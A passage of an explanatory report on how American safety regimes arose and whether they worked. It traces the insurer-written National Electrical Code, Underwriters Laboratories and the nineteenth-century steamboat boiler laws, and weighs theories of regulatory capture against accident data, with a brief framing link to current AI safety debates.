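# Where effective safety rules came from: industry standards, disasters and public campaigns

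## What counts as an origin, and how to tell whether a safety regime works

A safety regime is a set of rules meant to prevent injury or death, together with the bodies that write, check and enforce them. The United States has many, including those for house wiring, boilers, aircraft, meat, medicines, cars and nuclear plants. Scholars disagree about whether such regimes begin with firms that organised to police themselves, disasters that left governments little choice, or campaigners who won over the public and then the legislature. The question is which of these origins has produced rules that work.

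People debating artificial intelligence now ask where effective safety rules come from, because the companies that build the most capable models have published their own safety pledges while campaigners press for binding law and Congress considers bills. Supporters of each route look to older industries for precedents.

### Four questions inside one word

The origin of a safety regime covers four things: who drafted the first rules, what made firms or governments adopt them, who enforces them, and who pays for the testing, inspection and redesign. The pressure to adopt rules may come from a statute, an insurer's condition, a customer's contract, or the threat of a harsher law if firms do nothing. The enforcer may be a government inspector, an insurer that can refuse cover, or a trade association that can expel a member.

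The same four questions apply to every case that follows: who wrote the first rules, what forced their adoption, who enforces them, and who pays. The answers often point to different origins. For example, a company worked out the method of hazard control used in American meat plants, and the government made it compulsory after an outbreak of food poisoning. Asking only whether that regime came from industry or from a disaster doesn't separate their roles, because it came from both.

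Privately written rules most often gain binding force as consensus standards. These are technical rules that a committee of makers, users, insurers and officials agrees on, and they stay voluntary until a law or contract requires them. In *Revised Circular A-119* (2016), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to use such standards instead of ones the government writes for its own use, unless that would conflict with law or prove impractical. OMB favours them partly because they save the government the cost of writing its own. It wants the process open to participants on equal terms, with no single interest in control and a record good enough to settle objections and appeals. OMB's definition of a standard excludes institutional codes of ethics, so a company's own code of ethics does not count, however detailed.

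Certification is a separate step in which an outside body tests a product or inspects a firm and then states that it meets a standard. One organisation may write the standard, a second may certify products against it, and a city may refuse a permit to anyone without the certificate. In industry self-regulation, firms write and police the rules themselves, usually through an association.

Critics of all these arrangements most often charge that they have been captured, meaning that the firms a regulator or standards body is supposed to restrain have come to control it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, both at Harvard, have tried to define capture more exactly. In their definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces, capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation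 away from the public interest and toward the industry's. A single bad decision does not meet this definition, and neither does a rule that happens to suit large firms if they did nothing to bring it about.

People who accuse regulators of capture seldom give enough evidence, according to Carpenter and Moss (2014) in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission that regulated the railroads to adopt their view as it grew older and to protect them from harsher laws. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of early capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted, not whether the commission went on to behave that way.

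### Measuring whether harm fell

Here, a safety regime counts as effective if harm fell by more than the earlier trend and other causes would explain. An invented example shows why a fall in harm is not enough by itself.

Suppose that in the year before a safety rule takes effect, people use a certain machine for 100 million hours and 1,000 of them die, a rate of 10 deaths per million hours. Ten years later they use it for 150 million hours and 900 die, a rate of 6 per million hours. The death rate has fallen by 40 percent, but the number of deaths the rule prevented that year depends on what would have happened without it.

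| Assumption about the world without the rule | Expected deaths in year ten | Deaths the rule prevented (actual toll: 900) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate stays at 10 | 1,500 | 600 |
| The rate keeps falling by 3 percent a year, as it did before the rule | 1,106 | 206 |
| As above, and better emergency care, which arrived in the same decade, cuts deaths by a tenth | 996 | 96 |
| The earlier fall was 4 percent a year, with the same emergency care | 898 | none |

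The same record can support a claim that 600 lives were saved or that none were. The raw count is no more reliable, since it fell by only a tenth and doesn't account for the growth in use. The last two rows differ because their estimates of the earlier trend are one percentage point apart, and accident records from a century ago are often too sparse to estimate a trend that precisely.

The comparison can also understate a rule's benefit. Firms that see the rule coming may improve their products before it takes effect, and those gains are then counted as part of the earlier trend.

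American road deaths provide a real example of this argument. *The Nation*, which published the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's first article on car safety in 1959, uses the method in the table's top row. It starts from the death rate in 1966, the year Congress passed the first federal car safety law, when there were 5.50 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. It calculates that the toll would have been 167,956 if that rate had continued. In *What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?*, Semmens and Kresich (1987) objected that accident rates had been declining over the long term, which confounds any simple before-and-after comparison.

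The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman had gone further in 1975. He had an assistant estimate statistically what the death rate would have been without the new equipment, and, as he recalls in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, the estimate showed no benefit. His explanation was that belted drivers took more risks. Peltzman asked the right question, but his answer also depends on a model of what would have happened without the equipment, and holding different factors constant could change it.

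### Why lasting is a separate test

A safety regime is durable if officials or associations still enforce and revise it decades after its adoption. A rule can remain formally in effect long after anyone has stopped checking or updating it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* (1975) that regulatory agencies lag behind technology because, like any organisation with an assured existence, they have no incentive to respond.

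A regime's long survival is also weak evidence that it protects anyone. Wilson argues that the American system of separated powers makes a new programme hard to pass and, once it exists, equally hard to change. By then the programme has beneficiaries who care about it intensely, while everyone else cares a little. His example is farm support. Between 1950 and 1970 the number of American farms fell from about 5.6 million to fewer than three million, while government payments to farmers rose from $283 million to $3.2 billion.

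The economist W. Kip Viscusi applied similar reasoning to the federal limit on cotton dust in workplaces. He wrote in 1992 that large firms that had already paid to comply no longer asked for changes, presumably because the expense now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss do not dispute that this is possible. They point out that inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking, or broad public support could also explain the rule's stability, and that Viscusi had not ruled these out.

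Another difficulty is that a history of successful codes and agencies can show how each one began, but not how many others began the same way and failed.

### Three theories of where rules come from

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. Unlike a company, the state can coerce, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, handicap substitute products or fix prices. Firms usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. They prevail over the majority because each voter loses too little to learn about the issue, while the industry has enough at stake to supply a political party with votes and money. On this theory, established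 firms will have written the first safety rules or asked for the law, the cost will fall hardest on small or new rivals, and any drop in injuries will be a by-product.

Stigler's evidence is suggestive but rather narrow. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which legislators could defend as protecting the roads. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana favored the railroads more openly. They allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more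 and so competed with the trains.

However, a legislature that cared about the public would also produce the road-quality result. Stigler's second test, on when states began to license barbers, lawyers, dentists and other occupations, gave weaker results, and he conceded that more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant. The tests show that interests shape rules, but neither measured injuries, so they leave open whether the rules also protect people.

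Later writers have mostly kept Stigler's insight but dropped his "as a rule". An essay in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", which readers now attach to it. Peltzman, who shares much of Stigler's outlook, offers a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. A rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large, established firms. For example, drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and a big company can bear that expense far more easily than a small one. This version seems more useful for safety rules, since it allows for a regime that both saves lives and entrenches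 incumbents.

DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*, describes how Wilson sorted regulation by who gains and who pays. When a small group gains and everyone else pays a little, the result is client politics, which is roughly what Stigler described. When one small group gains and another pays, they compete as interest groups, and when gains and costs are both spread widely, ordinary majority politics decides. Safety rules tend to fall under what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, because they make millions of people slightly safer while a handful of manufacturers bear the cost. Since the manufacturers will organise and the public will not, someone has to act on the public's behalf, a "policy entrepreneur" such as a senator or campaigner who can stir an unorganised majority. If Wilson is right, a safety law will start with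 such a person, face opposition from the industry, and pass only in unusual circumstances.

Wilson had listed those circumstances in his 1975 essay: a crisis, a scandal, an extraordinary majority in Congress, an especially vigorous president, or media support. The need for them would explain why American regulation has come in bursts, which he dated to 1887–1890, 1906–1915, the 1930s and the later 1960s. It would also explain why the resulting laws are so sweeping, since a campaign based on moral appeals tends to end in a broad mandate or a very strict standard. Tiemstra (1992), in *Theories of Regulation and the History of Consumerism*, judged that Wilson's account fits the bursts, and the role of organised consumers in them, better than the Chicago theory.

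Wilson did not think it covered everything, and wrote in the 1980 book that a single explanation of regulatory politics would be about as helpful as a single explanation of disease. DeLong reports a sharper objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This is common with new technologies.

John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied the federal government, was more interested in timing. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains his 1984 argument that noticing problems, developing solutions and choosing among them happen in separate "streams", rather than one after another. Attention jumps from one problem to another. Solutions take far longer, because specialists must float an idea, revise it and make it affordable and politically acceptable. Politicians' willingness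 to act depends on elections and the public mood. A law passes when all three streams come together in a brief "window of opportunity", and most windows close unused. Nobody can draft a good solution in that time, so advocates prepare theirs beforehand and, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". His theory implies that a disaster determines when a safety law passes, while the law's content comes from earlier work, perhaps on some other problem. It also implies that a disaster will tend not to lead to a law if no draft is ready.

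The evidence on scandals fits that last point reasonably well. Pepper Culpepper of Oxford and Taeku Lee of Harvard find that corporate scandals can often mobilise the public against big business, but the Niskanen Center's *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy?*, an interview with the two, describes the path from mobilisation to new policy as mixed, especially in the United States. Kingdon's scheme is also so flexible that an analyst can identify a policy window only because a law passed, which does not explain the law. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied the scheme in a meaningful way between 2000 and 2014, in at least 65 countries, but they doubt whether researchers can define its concepts well enough to test cause and effect.

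The same law could fit all three theories, since Stigler writes mainly about who benefits, Wilson about what it takes to overcome opposition, and Kingdon about when laws pass. Historical records can still count for or against each one. A draft that predates the disaster supports Kingdon. Testimony from manufacturers against the bill supports Wilson. If the largest manufacturers testified in favour of it and small competitors then disappeared, that supports Stigler.

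## Electrical codes: rules written by fire insurers

Fire insurers wrote the first American rules for electric wiring, but insurers are not central to any of the three theories. They did not make electrical equipment, so the rules would not protect them from competitors. They also had a reason to act without a scandal, because they paid for the buildings that burned.

### The first rules

Thomas Edison demonstrated a practical light bulb in 1879, and factories, shops and theatres soon began to install electric light. Installers had no agreed method. Thin wires overheated, and poor insulation let current leak into metal fittings. Arc lamps, which make light by passing current across a gap between two carbon rods, could drop burning particles. By 1881 one insurer had counted 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills.

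The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, adopted seven wiring rules on October 19 of that year. Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) reprints them in full, in a 1950 account by an official of the insurers' national board. Wires had to have 50 percent more capacity than the lamps needed, and two coats of insulation. They had to run at least 2.5 inches apart for bulbs and 8 inches for arc lamps. Arc lamps needed glass globes closed at the bottom, and every building that took current from outside needed a shut-off where the wires came in.

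Anyone who wanted electric light also had to apply to the New York Board for permission. The application had to state the number of lamps and an electrician's estimate of the current, and include at least three feet of the wire. The Board had no legal power to forbid a lamp, but its members could refuse to insure the building. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, adopted the New York rules in 1882, and Boston's insurers issued a similar set a month later.

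### One code in place of five

Other bodies also wrote rules. By 1896, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*, the country had five incompatible electrical codes, which made it hard to manufacture products or train electricians for a national market. Most inspectors still came from the insurance industry.

An earlier attempt at a single code had failed, according to the minutes of the first National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, held in New York in March 1896. In 1890 the National Electric Light Association, which represented the electricity suppliers, met fourteen insurance organisations at Cape May, New Jersey. They agreed on the outline of a common code and set up a joint bureau to maintain it. Insurers' associations around the country adopted the code, but the bureau's president never called another meeting. At the conference, William Brophy, speaking for the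 light companies, complained that the insurers had since amended the rules without them. William McDevitt, who worked for Philadelphia's insurers, largely agreed. He had once proposed inviting the light companies into an association of inspectors, and some members had objected.

Electrical Contractor credits Francis Crocker, a Columbia University professor, with organising the 1896 conference. But according to the minutes, the light companies initiated it, and their committee chairman, William Hammer, called the delegates together and then presided.

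The suppliers had a commercial reason to want stable rules. Their president, C. H. Wilmerding, told the meeting that inspectors often advised them to throw out large stocks of material that no longer met the rules. Brophy complained about competitors. He said legitimate electricians gave him no trouble, but others took jobs for less than proper work cost and hid the results from inspectors. Stigler would recognise that argument, since a code that drives out dangerous cut-price installers also protects established firms from competition. The minutes give no way to separate that motive from concern for safety.

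Alfred Stone, the architects' delegate, saw the risk of letting companies write rules for their own products. General Electric and Westinghouse had sent representatives, but the Western Electric Company had not. Stone asked whether manufacturers should have seats at all and, if so, why only some did. The General Electric delegate said he understood the point and moved that a committee consider how to organise the body.

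The drafters sent their text to more than 1,200 reviewers in the United States and Europe, according to a short history by PASS, and revised it in response. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897 lists nine sponsoring associations, including groups representing architects, engineers, fire chiefs, street railways, light companies and insurers, but no individual manufacturer. The insurers adopted the code in place of their own rules, and its title page still described it as theirs. The code's 72 rules left much to the "Inspection Department having jurisdiction", which could waive a requirement in writing or decide what counted as an approved enclosure for a motor.

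The sequence fits Kingdon's account, in which solutions often exist before there is an opportunity to adopt them. W. J. Jenks, who had worked on the 1890 code, told the delegates that it had already served as the groundwork for its successors and needed only trimming and updating. The pressure for the 1896 agreement came from a run of ordinary losses and the nuisance of conflicting rules, rather than from any single disaster.

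### From the Chicago fair to a testing laboratory

William Henry Merrill, who represented the National Board at the conference, had by then spent two years testing electrical products for insurers. He had trained as an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and become an inspector for Boston's insurers, who had rejected his proposal that they test equipment before it went on sale.

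Merrill's opportunity came at the World's Columbian Exposition, the 1893 Chicago fair, whose builders ran miles of wire through halls faced with plaster and jute. Insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of the organisation Merrill later founded. The threat led the fair's director, Daniel Burnham, to strengthen the fire service, the water supply and the inspections. The insurers brought Merrill from Boston to check the wiring and alarms, and they issued the policies partly because of his findings.

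The fair "ran without a major electrical fire", according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The authorised history records that smaller electrical fires continued. It also describes a blaze in the Cold Storage Building that killed twelve firemen, most of whom fell when a badly designed smokestack collapsed.

In 1894 insurers and some equipment makers backed Merrill's Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which worked above the stables of a fire patrol station. Its equipment cost about $350, according to Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), for which the laboratory held the copyright. Brearley writes that insurers set the place up "for purposes of pure self-interest". It became Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901, and in 1906 it began to issue a label for products that met its standards. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* says the 1903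 fire, which killed more than 600 people, helped inspire the label. Brearley gives a more practical reason, which is that manufacturers needed a way to show that their products still met a standard they had once passed. The fire may have hastened the label, but the insurers had started testing almost a decade earlier.

Insurers covered much of the laboratory's costs at first. In 1917 it separated its finances from the National Board, which feared lawsuits from firms whose products had failed. The laboratory then relied on fees from the manufacturers whose products it judged, an obvious conflict of interest. Merrill's main protection was to charge the same fee whether a product passed or failed, and about half failed. Brearley writes that a relieved manufacturer once gave four engineers a thousand-dollar watch each, and that they handed the watches to Merrill, who returned them all.

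### From an insurer's loss to a city's law

Boiler insurers were already inspecting what they covered, but electrical insurers built a system with more steps, which extended to products they would never see. Brearley describes how it worked in the early 1920s.

An insurer sets premiums from schedules that put a price on each hazard. If it underestimates how often a type of switch starts fires, it loses money, so it needs someone to test the switches. Manufacturers sent samples to the laboratory and paid for the tests. Engineers checked that each product suited its purpose, was strong enough and well insulated, and did not overheat or produce unintended arcs. They ran one batch of switches through 6,000 operations. They also tested misuse by stalling motors with the current on and tying down the foot switch of a hot-air hand dryer to see whether it would set fire to anything nearby. A council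 of outside experts, 48 of them for electrical goods, then reviewed the findings before the laboratory listed the product.

A good sample did not guarantee that later units would be as good, so inspectors also visited the factories, sometimes unannounced, and the laboratory retested labelled goods bought from shops. One manufacturer with twelve plants making labelled goods considered the visits unnecessary because his own specifications were stricter. The inspectors found that some plants ignored his specifications and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods, and he needed three years to correct these problems.

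The label had value because so many people looked for it. Building owners wanted the best insurance rate, so contractors bought labelled goods and wholesalers stocked them. City inspectors also relied on the label because they could see how a wire ran through a wall but could not judge its rubber insulation. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, a box of electrical receptacles sold for ten dollars a hundred after the auctioneer said they were approved. When the buyer found that the laboratory had not listed them, the auctioneer resold them for four dollars a hundred.

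Insurers alone could not enforce wiring rules on owners without a policy or on electricians who concealed their work. Morris Mead, who ran Pittsburgh's electrical bureau, raised this problem at the 1896 conference. His city enforced its wiring rules by ordinance, and he did not want a national code to depend on "Please, will you." Massachusetts already required every city to appoint an inspector of wires.

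Like other consensus standards, the code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, usually by naming an edition in a statute or regulation. After that, according to Electrical Contractor's *Risky Business*, "anything less is illegal." Local inspectors review permit applications, check the work and can refuse to approve it. Some places add their own amendments, usually stricter ones. The code covers how electricians install equipment, while separate product standards, many from Merrill's laboratory, cover the equipment itself.

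Insurers concerned with sprinklers founded the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) in 1896, and it became the code's publisher in 1911, according to Electrical Contractor's *Origin Story*. Merrill had just finished a term as the NFPA's president. The federal government did not try to take over the code. The federal Bureau of Standards had its own *National Electrical Safety Code*, which dealt with accidents more broadly and partly paralleled the fire code, and the bureau reached an early understanding with the NFPA's committee to avoid conflict.

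### Revising the code and adopting it

The NFPA now issues a new edition every three years. Panels of volunteers from manufacturers, electricians' unions, insurers, utilities, testing laboratories and government write it, and anyone may propose a change. EC&M's *Top 25 Changes in the 2026 National Electrical Code* (2025) gives the totals for the latest round:

| Stage | What happens | Number for the 2026 edition |
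|---|---|---|
| Public input | Anyone proposes a change | 3,933 |
| First revisions | The panels draft their changes | 1,507 |
| Public comments | Anyone responds to the draft | 1,800 |
| Second revisions | The panels amend the draft | 894 |
| Certified amending motions | Objectors may ask the NFPA's members to reverse a panel | 63 |

The National Electrical Code has grown a good deal since 1897. The 2020 edition ran to nearly 900 pages, according to *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019) by NEMA, the trade association of electrical manufacturers.

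The NFPA released the current edition, the 2026 code, in August 2025. That autumn, EC&M's *Unpacking Key Revisions to the 2026 NEC* reported that no state had begun adopting it. By then the 2023 edition was in force in 20 states, the 2020 edition in 19, the 2017 edition in five and the 2008 edition in two, according to Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment that has an interest in prompt adoption. Texas put the 2026 edition into effect on September 1, 2026 (Houston Permitting Center, *2026 National Electrical Code Effective September 1, 2026*), and Washington State adopted it that November (Occupational Health & Safety, *Washington Updates Electrical Safety Code and Workplace Accommodation Rules*, 2026). States also review the text themselves. Minutes from the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry (2025) show the state's electricity board going through the changes, marking those that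 needed a cost analysis and inviting public input.

The NFPA describes the code as "adopted in all 50 states", which is true only if partial and local adoption count. NEMA's *Adoption of the National Electrical Code by State or Local Jurisdiction*, a survey from around 2018, recorded that Alabama had adopted the code statewide only for state buildings, schools, hotels and film studios. Alaska had adopted it statewide but had three inspectors for everywhere outside Anchorage, Fairbanks and Juneau.

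Nearly 130 years after the first edition, the regime is plainly durable.

### Whether fires fell

The evidence that the code reduced harm is much weaker than the evidence that it lasted. No study compares electrical fires per wired building before and after 1897. Such a study would have to account for insulation and equipment that were already improving because both insurers and customers demanded it.

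Brearley claims that the laboratory saved thousands of lives a year but shows no calculation. His most specific evidence is that people used to blame "defective insulation" for fires of unknown origin and by 1923 had practically stopped. That may or may not mean that defective insulation was causing fewer fires. On the same page he says that overheated electrical appliances still caused thousands of fires a year.

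Recent figures are better but still don't settle the question. The NFPA estimates that electrical failure or malfunction played a part in about 47,700 American home fires in 2011, and in about 46,700 a year from 2015 to 2019, when such fires killed about 390 people a year. The number of homes grew slightly over that period, so the rate per home fell a little. A new edition of the code applies mainly to new buildings and major rewiring, and older houses keep their existing wiring, so even a good rule would take decades to affect national totals noticeably.

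The case for these rules therefore rests mostly on how they work. Insulation that fails a factory test does not end up in a wall, and a correctly sized fuse cuts the current before the wire overheats. These effects are hard to doubt, but nobody has measured how many more fires the rules prevented than manufacturers and electricians would have prevented without them.

Insurers' priorities also contributed to harm that doesn't appear in fire statistics. The first product in the laboratory's official reports was an asbestos paper, which Merrill found fireproof but useless as an electrical insulator. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that it and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, long before its danger to the lungs became clear. Fire insurers paid for burned buildings, so they had little financial reason to look for a disease that appeared decades after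 exposure.

### Three failures

The clearest known abuse of the code's procedure came in 1980. Indian Head, a conduit manufacturer, proposed that the 1981 edition permit plastic conduit (the tubing that carries wires through a building) alongside steel. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed only a majority vote of the members present at the NFPA's annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association, attend and vote no. Allied's recruits included sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. Group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board, which decided that the steel group had got around the rules without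 breaking them.

Indian Head sued under antitrust law and won $3.8 million in damages, which the law triples. Allied Tube invoked a doctrine that lets firms lobby government freely, even for laws that hurt their rivals. It argued that influencing the NFPA was much the same as lobbying a legislature, since so many states adopted the code almost word for word. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because the NFPA's members included firms with a financial stake in the outcome, and nobody had elected them or given them public authority. The code could spread a bad rule as effectively as a good one because, as the Court noted, laboratories would generally not list a product that the code excluded, and many insurers, inspectors and contractors would not accept it.

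The system has a reasonable defence. The steel makers raised a real safety question, since burning plastic conduit gives off toxic fumes, even if packing a meeting was a poor way to settle it. The expert panel had reached its own view, the courts punished the abuse, and the code permitted plastic conduit in low buildings in 1984 and in all buildings in 1987. One packed vote would not amount to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. People must now have been NFPA members for 180 days before they can vote. The two dissenting justices warned that antitrust suits would discourage firms from contributing to private standards at all.

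The Federal Pacific Electric case exposed a weakness in testing. The company sold millions of household circuit breakers, which are meant to cut the current when a wire carries too much. In 1980 its new owner, Reliance Electric, disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained Underwriters Laboratories listings for breakers by deceptive means. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods, opened an investigation but closed it in 1983 without deciding whether the breakers were dangerous, saying that the necessary data would cost several million dollars to gather. A New Jersey court later found that the company had knowingly sold breakers that had not passed the tests their labels implied. In a 2012 paper, the engineers Jesse Aronstein and Richard Lowry estimated that the breakers contributed to about 2,800 fires a year, a figure that depends on assumptions about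 how often a breaker fails when needed.

Repeated factory visits were supposed to catch this kind of gap between the sample and the product, but in this case the company's new owner disclosed it. Defenders can fairly say that no certification scheme can prevent all fraud, and that the label gave the New Jersey plaintiffs a clear promise to sue over. No one removed the breakers already in people's homes, and many are still there.

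Home builders have fought the code when states write it into law. The 1999 edition required arc-fault interrupters, devices that shut off a circuit when they detect dangerous sparking, for bedrooms in new homes from 2002. Later editions extended the requirement to most living areas. The National Association of Home Builders and its state affiliates objected to the cost and argued that most electrical fires start in older houses, which the rule does not cover. Several states deleted or narrowed the requirement when they adopted the code.

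Safety advocates see this as an industry weakening a rule that experts had already settled, and point out that today's new house will have old wiring in forty years. The builders' case is stronger than this suggests, because companies that make the devices sit on the panels that require them, while the home buyers who pay for them mostly do not. State legislatures and building boards at least answer to voters, and their power to amend the code is one of the few outside checks on a private committee. Comparing fires in new homes between states that kept the requirement and states that cut it would be a fair test of both claims.

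## Steam boilers: federal inspectors on rivers, insurers and engineers on land

Americans regulated steam boilers in two ways, which allows a comparison that electric wiring does not. On rivers and lakes, Congress wrote the rules, usually after a disaster, and writers on AI now cite those laws as a precedent. On land there was no federal law, and an insurance company, the boiler makers and a society of engineers did most of the regulating. The danger was much the same in both places. When the water in a boiler fell too low, the fire weakened the exposed iron until the steam tore it open.

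### Three river laws

Congress took fourteen years to pass its first steamboat law after the Aetna exploded in New York harbor in 1824, killing 13 people. A bill on the subject died in the House that year. In 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor near Memphis killed about 60. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water inside turned into explosive hydrogen. But according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), few people on the rivers knew of the institute's report, and its separate edition ran to only 500 copies.

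In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The Senate had already passed a bill that year, and the House followed. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law in July. It required a boiler inspection every six months and a hull inspection every year. A federal judge appointed the inspectors when an owner applied, and the owner paid each of them five dollars. They had to give an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the law prescribed no test. Otherwise, the law relied on punishment. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labor for manslaughter, and courts were to treat any boiler explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

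The legal history *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) lists the complaints that the Commissioner of Patents had collected for the Senate by 1848. Judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people who applied to be inspectors. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers. Inspectors competed for fees, and a captain could choose the most lenient one along his route. Juries would not convict a captain or engineer of manslaughter for simple carelessness. Prosecutors brought 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and the government later remitted all or part of the penalty in six of those. The law's one firm rule for running a boiler was that crews open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, and this may have set off some explosions.

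Marine insurers did not fill the gap. By 1842, Mashaw notes, they had stopped covering steamboats for losses from boiler explosions.

The second law followed another wreck. On July 28, 1852, the Henry Clay, which had been racing a rival down the Hudson, caught fire, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a new Steamboat Act 33 days later. It had 43 sections, compared with 13 in the old law, and not all of it was drafted in that month. A Senate committee had recommended many of its technical provisions in 1840. Kingdon's account fits well here, since the wreck, which involved no boiler explosion, helped decide when the law passed but had little to do with its contents.

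The 1852 Act replaced the inspector's opinion with a yearly test, in which inspectors filled each boiler with water and pumped it up to one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Makers had to stamp their iron plates with their name and the grade of iron. Boilers needed two safety valves, one in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who were paid by the government and met once a year to issue regulations, according to Marine Link's *This Day in Coast Guard History* (2010). Local inspectors under them licensed engineers and pilots.

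Steamboat owners on the east coast tended to oppose the bill, while western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, which it did. Owners also pushed for licensing, which Langlois and colleagues think may have let them shift some of the cost of training onto the government and the engineers. Congress dropped the presumption of negligence at the owners' urging. According to Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008), a patented safety guard that the Treasury introduced on the western rivers was a failure.

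The third law, which Congress passed in 1871, dealt with enforcement. It came six years after the Sultana exploded near Memphis on April 27, 1865, killing as many as 1,800 people. The boat had a legal capacity of 376 passengers and was carrying more than 2,400, most of them Union soldiers just out of Confederate prison camps. The man who had patched its boiler at Vicksburg told the inquiry that the captain was in too much of a hurry for a proper repair, according to the Coast Guard history by Voulgaris (2026), in *Written in Blood*. The 1871 law put the inspectors under a central office in Washington, extended their authority from the passenger boats covered by the 1852 system to all steam vessels except the government's own, and required licenses for masters and chief mates.

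Central control did not guarantee good inspections. In June 1904, a month after passing inspection, the excursion steamer General Slocum burned in New York's East River, killing more than 1,000 people. President Theodore Roosevelt fired the inspectors responsible. The inspection service continued, and its duties later passed to the Coast Guard, permanently from 1946.

### How many explosions the laws prevented

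The standard account of these laws is *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, a 1966 article by the historian John G. Burke. Burke argues that public outrage and scientific findings slowly overcame a belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. Mashaw accepts that the laws were the first in which Congress closely regulated a particular industry, but finds little evidence for Burke's claim that constitutional doubts had held Congress back. Langlois and colleagues, who are economists, question whether the unregulated system was failing.

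They estimated how far passengers and crew traveled on the western rivers each year and set the explosions against that distance. Their yearly rates and traffic estimates yield these totals:

| Years | Law in force | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | Almost none | 63 | 21 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | 1838 Act | 151 | 9 | 1,557 | 92 |
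| 1853–1860 | 1852 Act | 47 | 2.3 | 578 | 28 |

Deaths rose under the first law even though the risk per mile fell, because traffic grew so fast. Langlois and colleagues credit the falling risk mainly to better machinery and better-managed boats, and found that the 1838 Act made no significant difference. That finding is open to doubt because they did not publish the regression behind it, and in their own data the explosion rate roughly doubled between 1831 and 1838, then fell by more than half in 1839. Still, it is hard to see how five-dollar inspections without a test could have caused that drop.

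The evidence for the 1852 Act is much better. Langlois and colleagues' projection of the earlier trend implies about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860 if Congress had done nothing, but there were 47. Some of the difference is probably due to equipment that was spreading anyway. Around 1850 boats were adopting glass water gauges and a separate pump, known on the rivers as the "doctor", that kept water flowing into the boilers while the boat was docked. The estimated benefit also shrinks, from about 17 explosions prevented in 1853 to four in 1860, as the projection approaches the actual count. Even so, this is stronger evidence of effectiveness than anyone has produced for the electrical code.

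Other death tolls need care. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* says seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act, but Langlois and colleagues estimate about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) gives a toll of more than 700 for all steamboat disasters from 1847 to 1852.

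The best figures for later decades come from the boiler manufacturer E. D. Meier (1903), who used the Steamboat Inspection Service's records in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*. He calculated one death for every 138,700 passengers in the decade from 1858, one for every 821,600 in the next, and one for every 2.3 million in the decade after that. The first decade included the Civil War and the Sultana disaster, so the figures overstate the improvement.

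### Insurers and boiler makers on land

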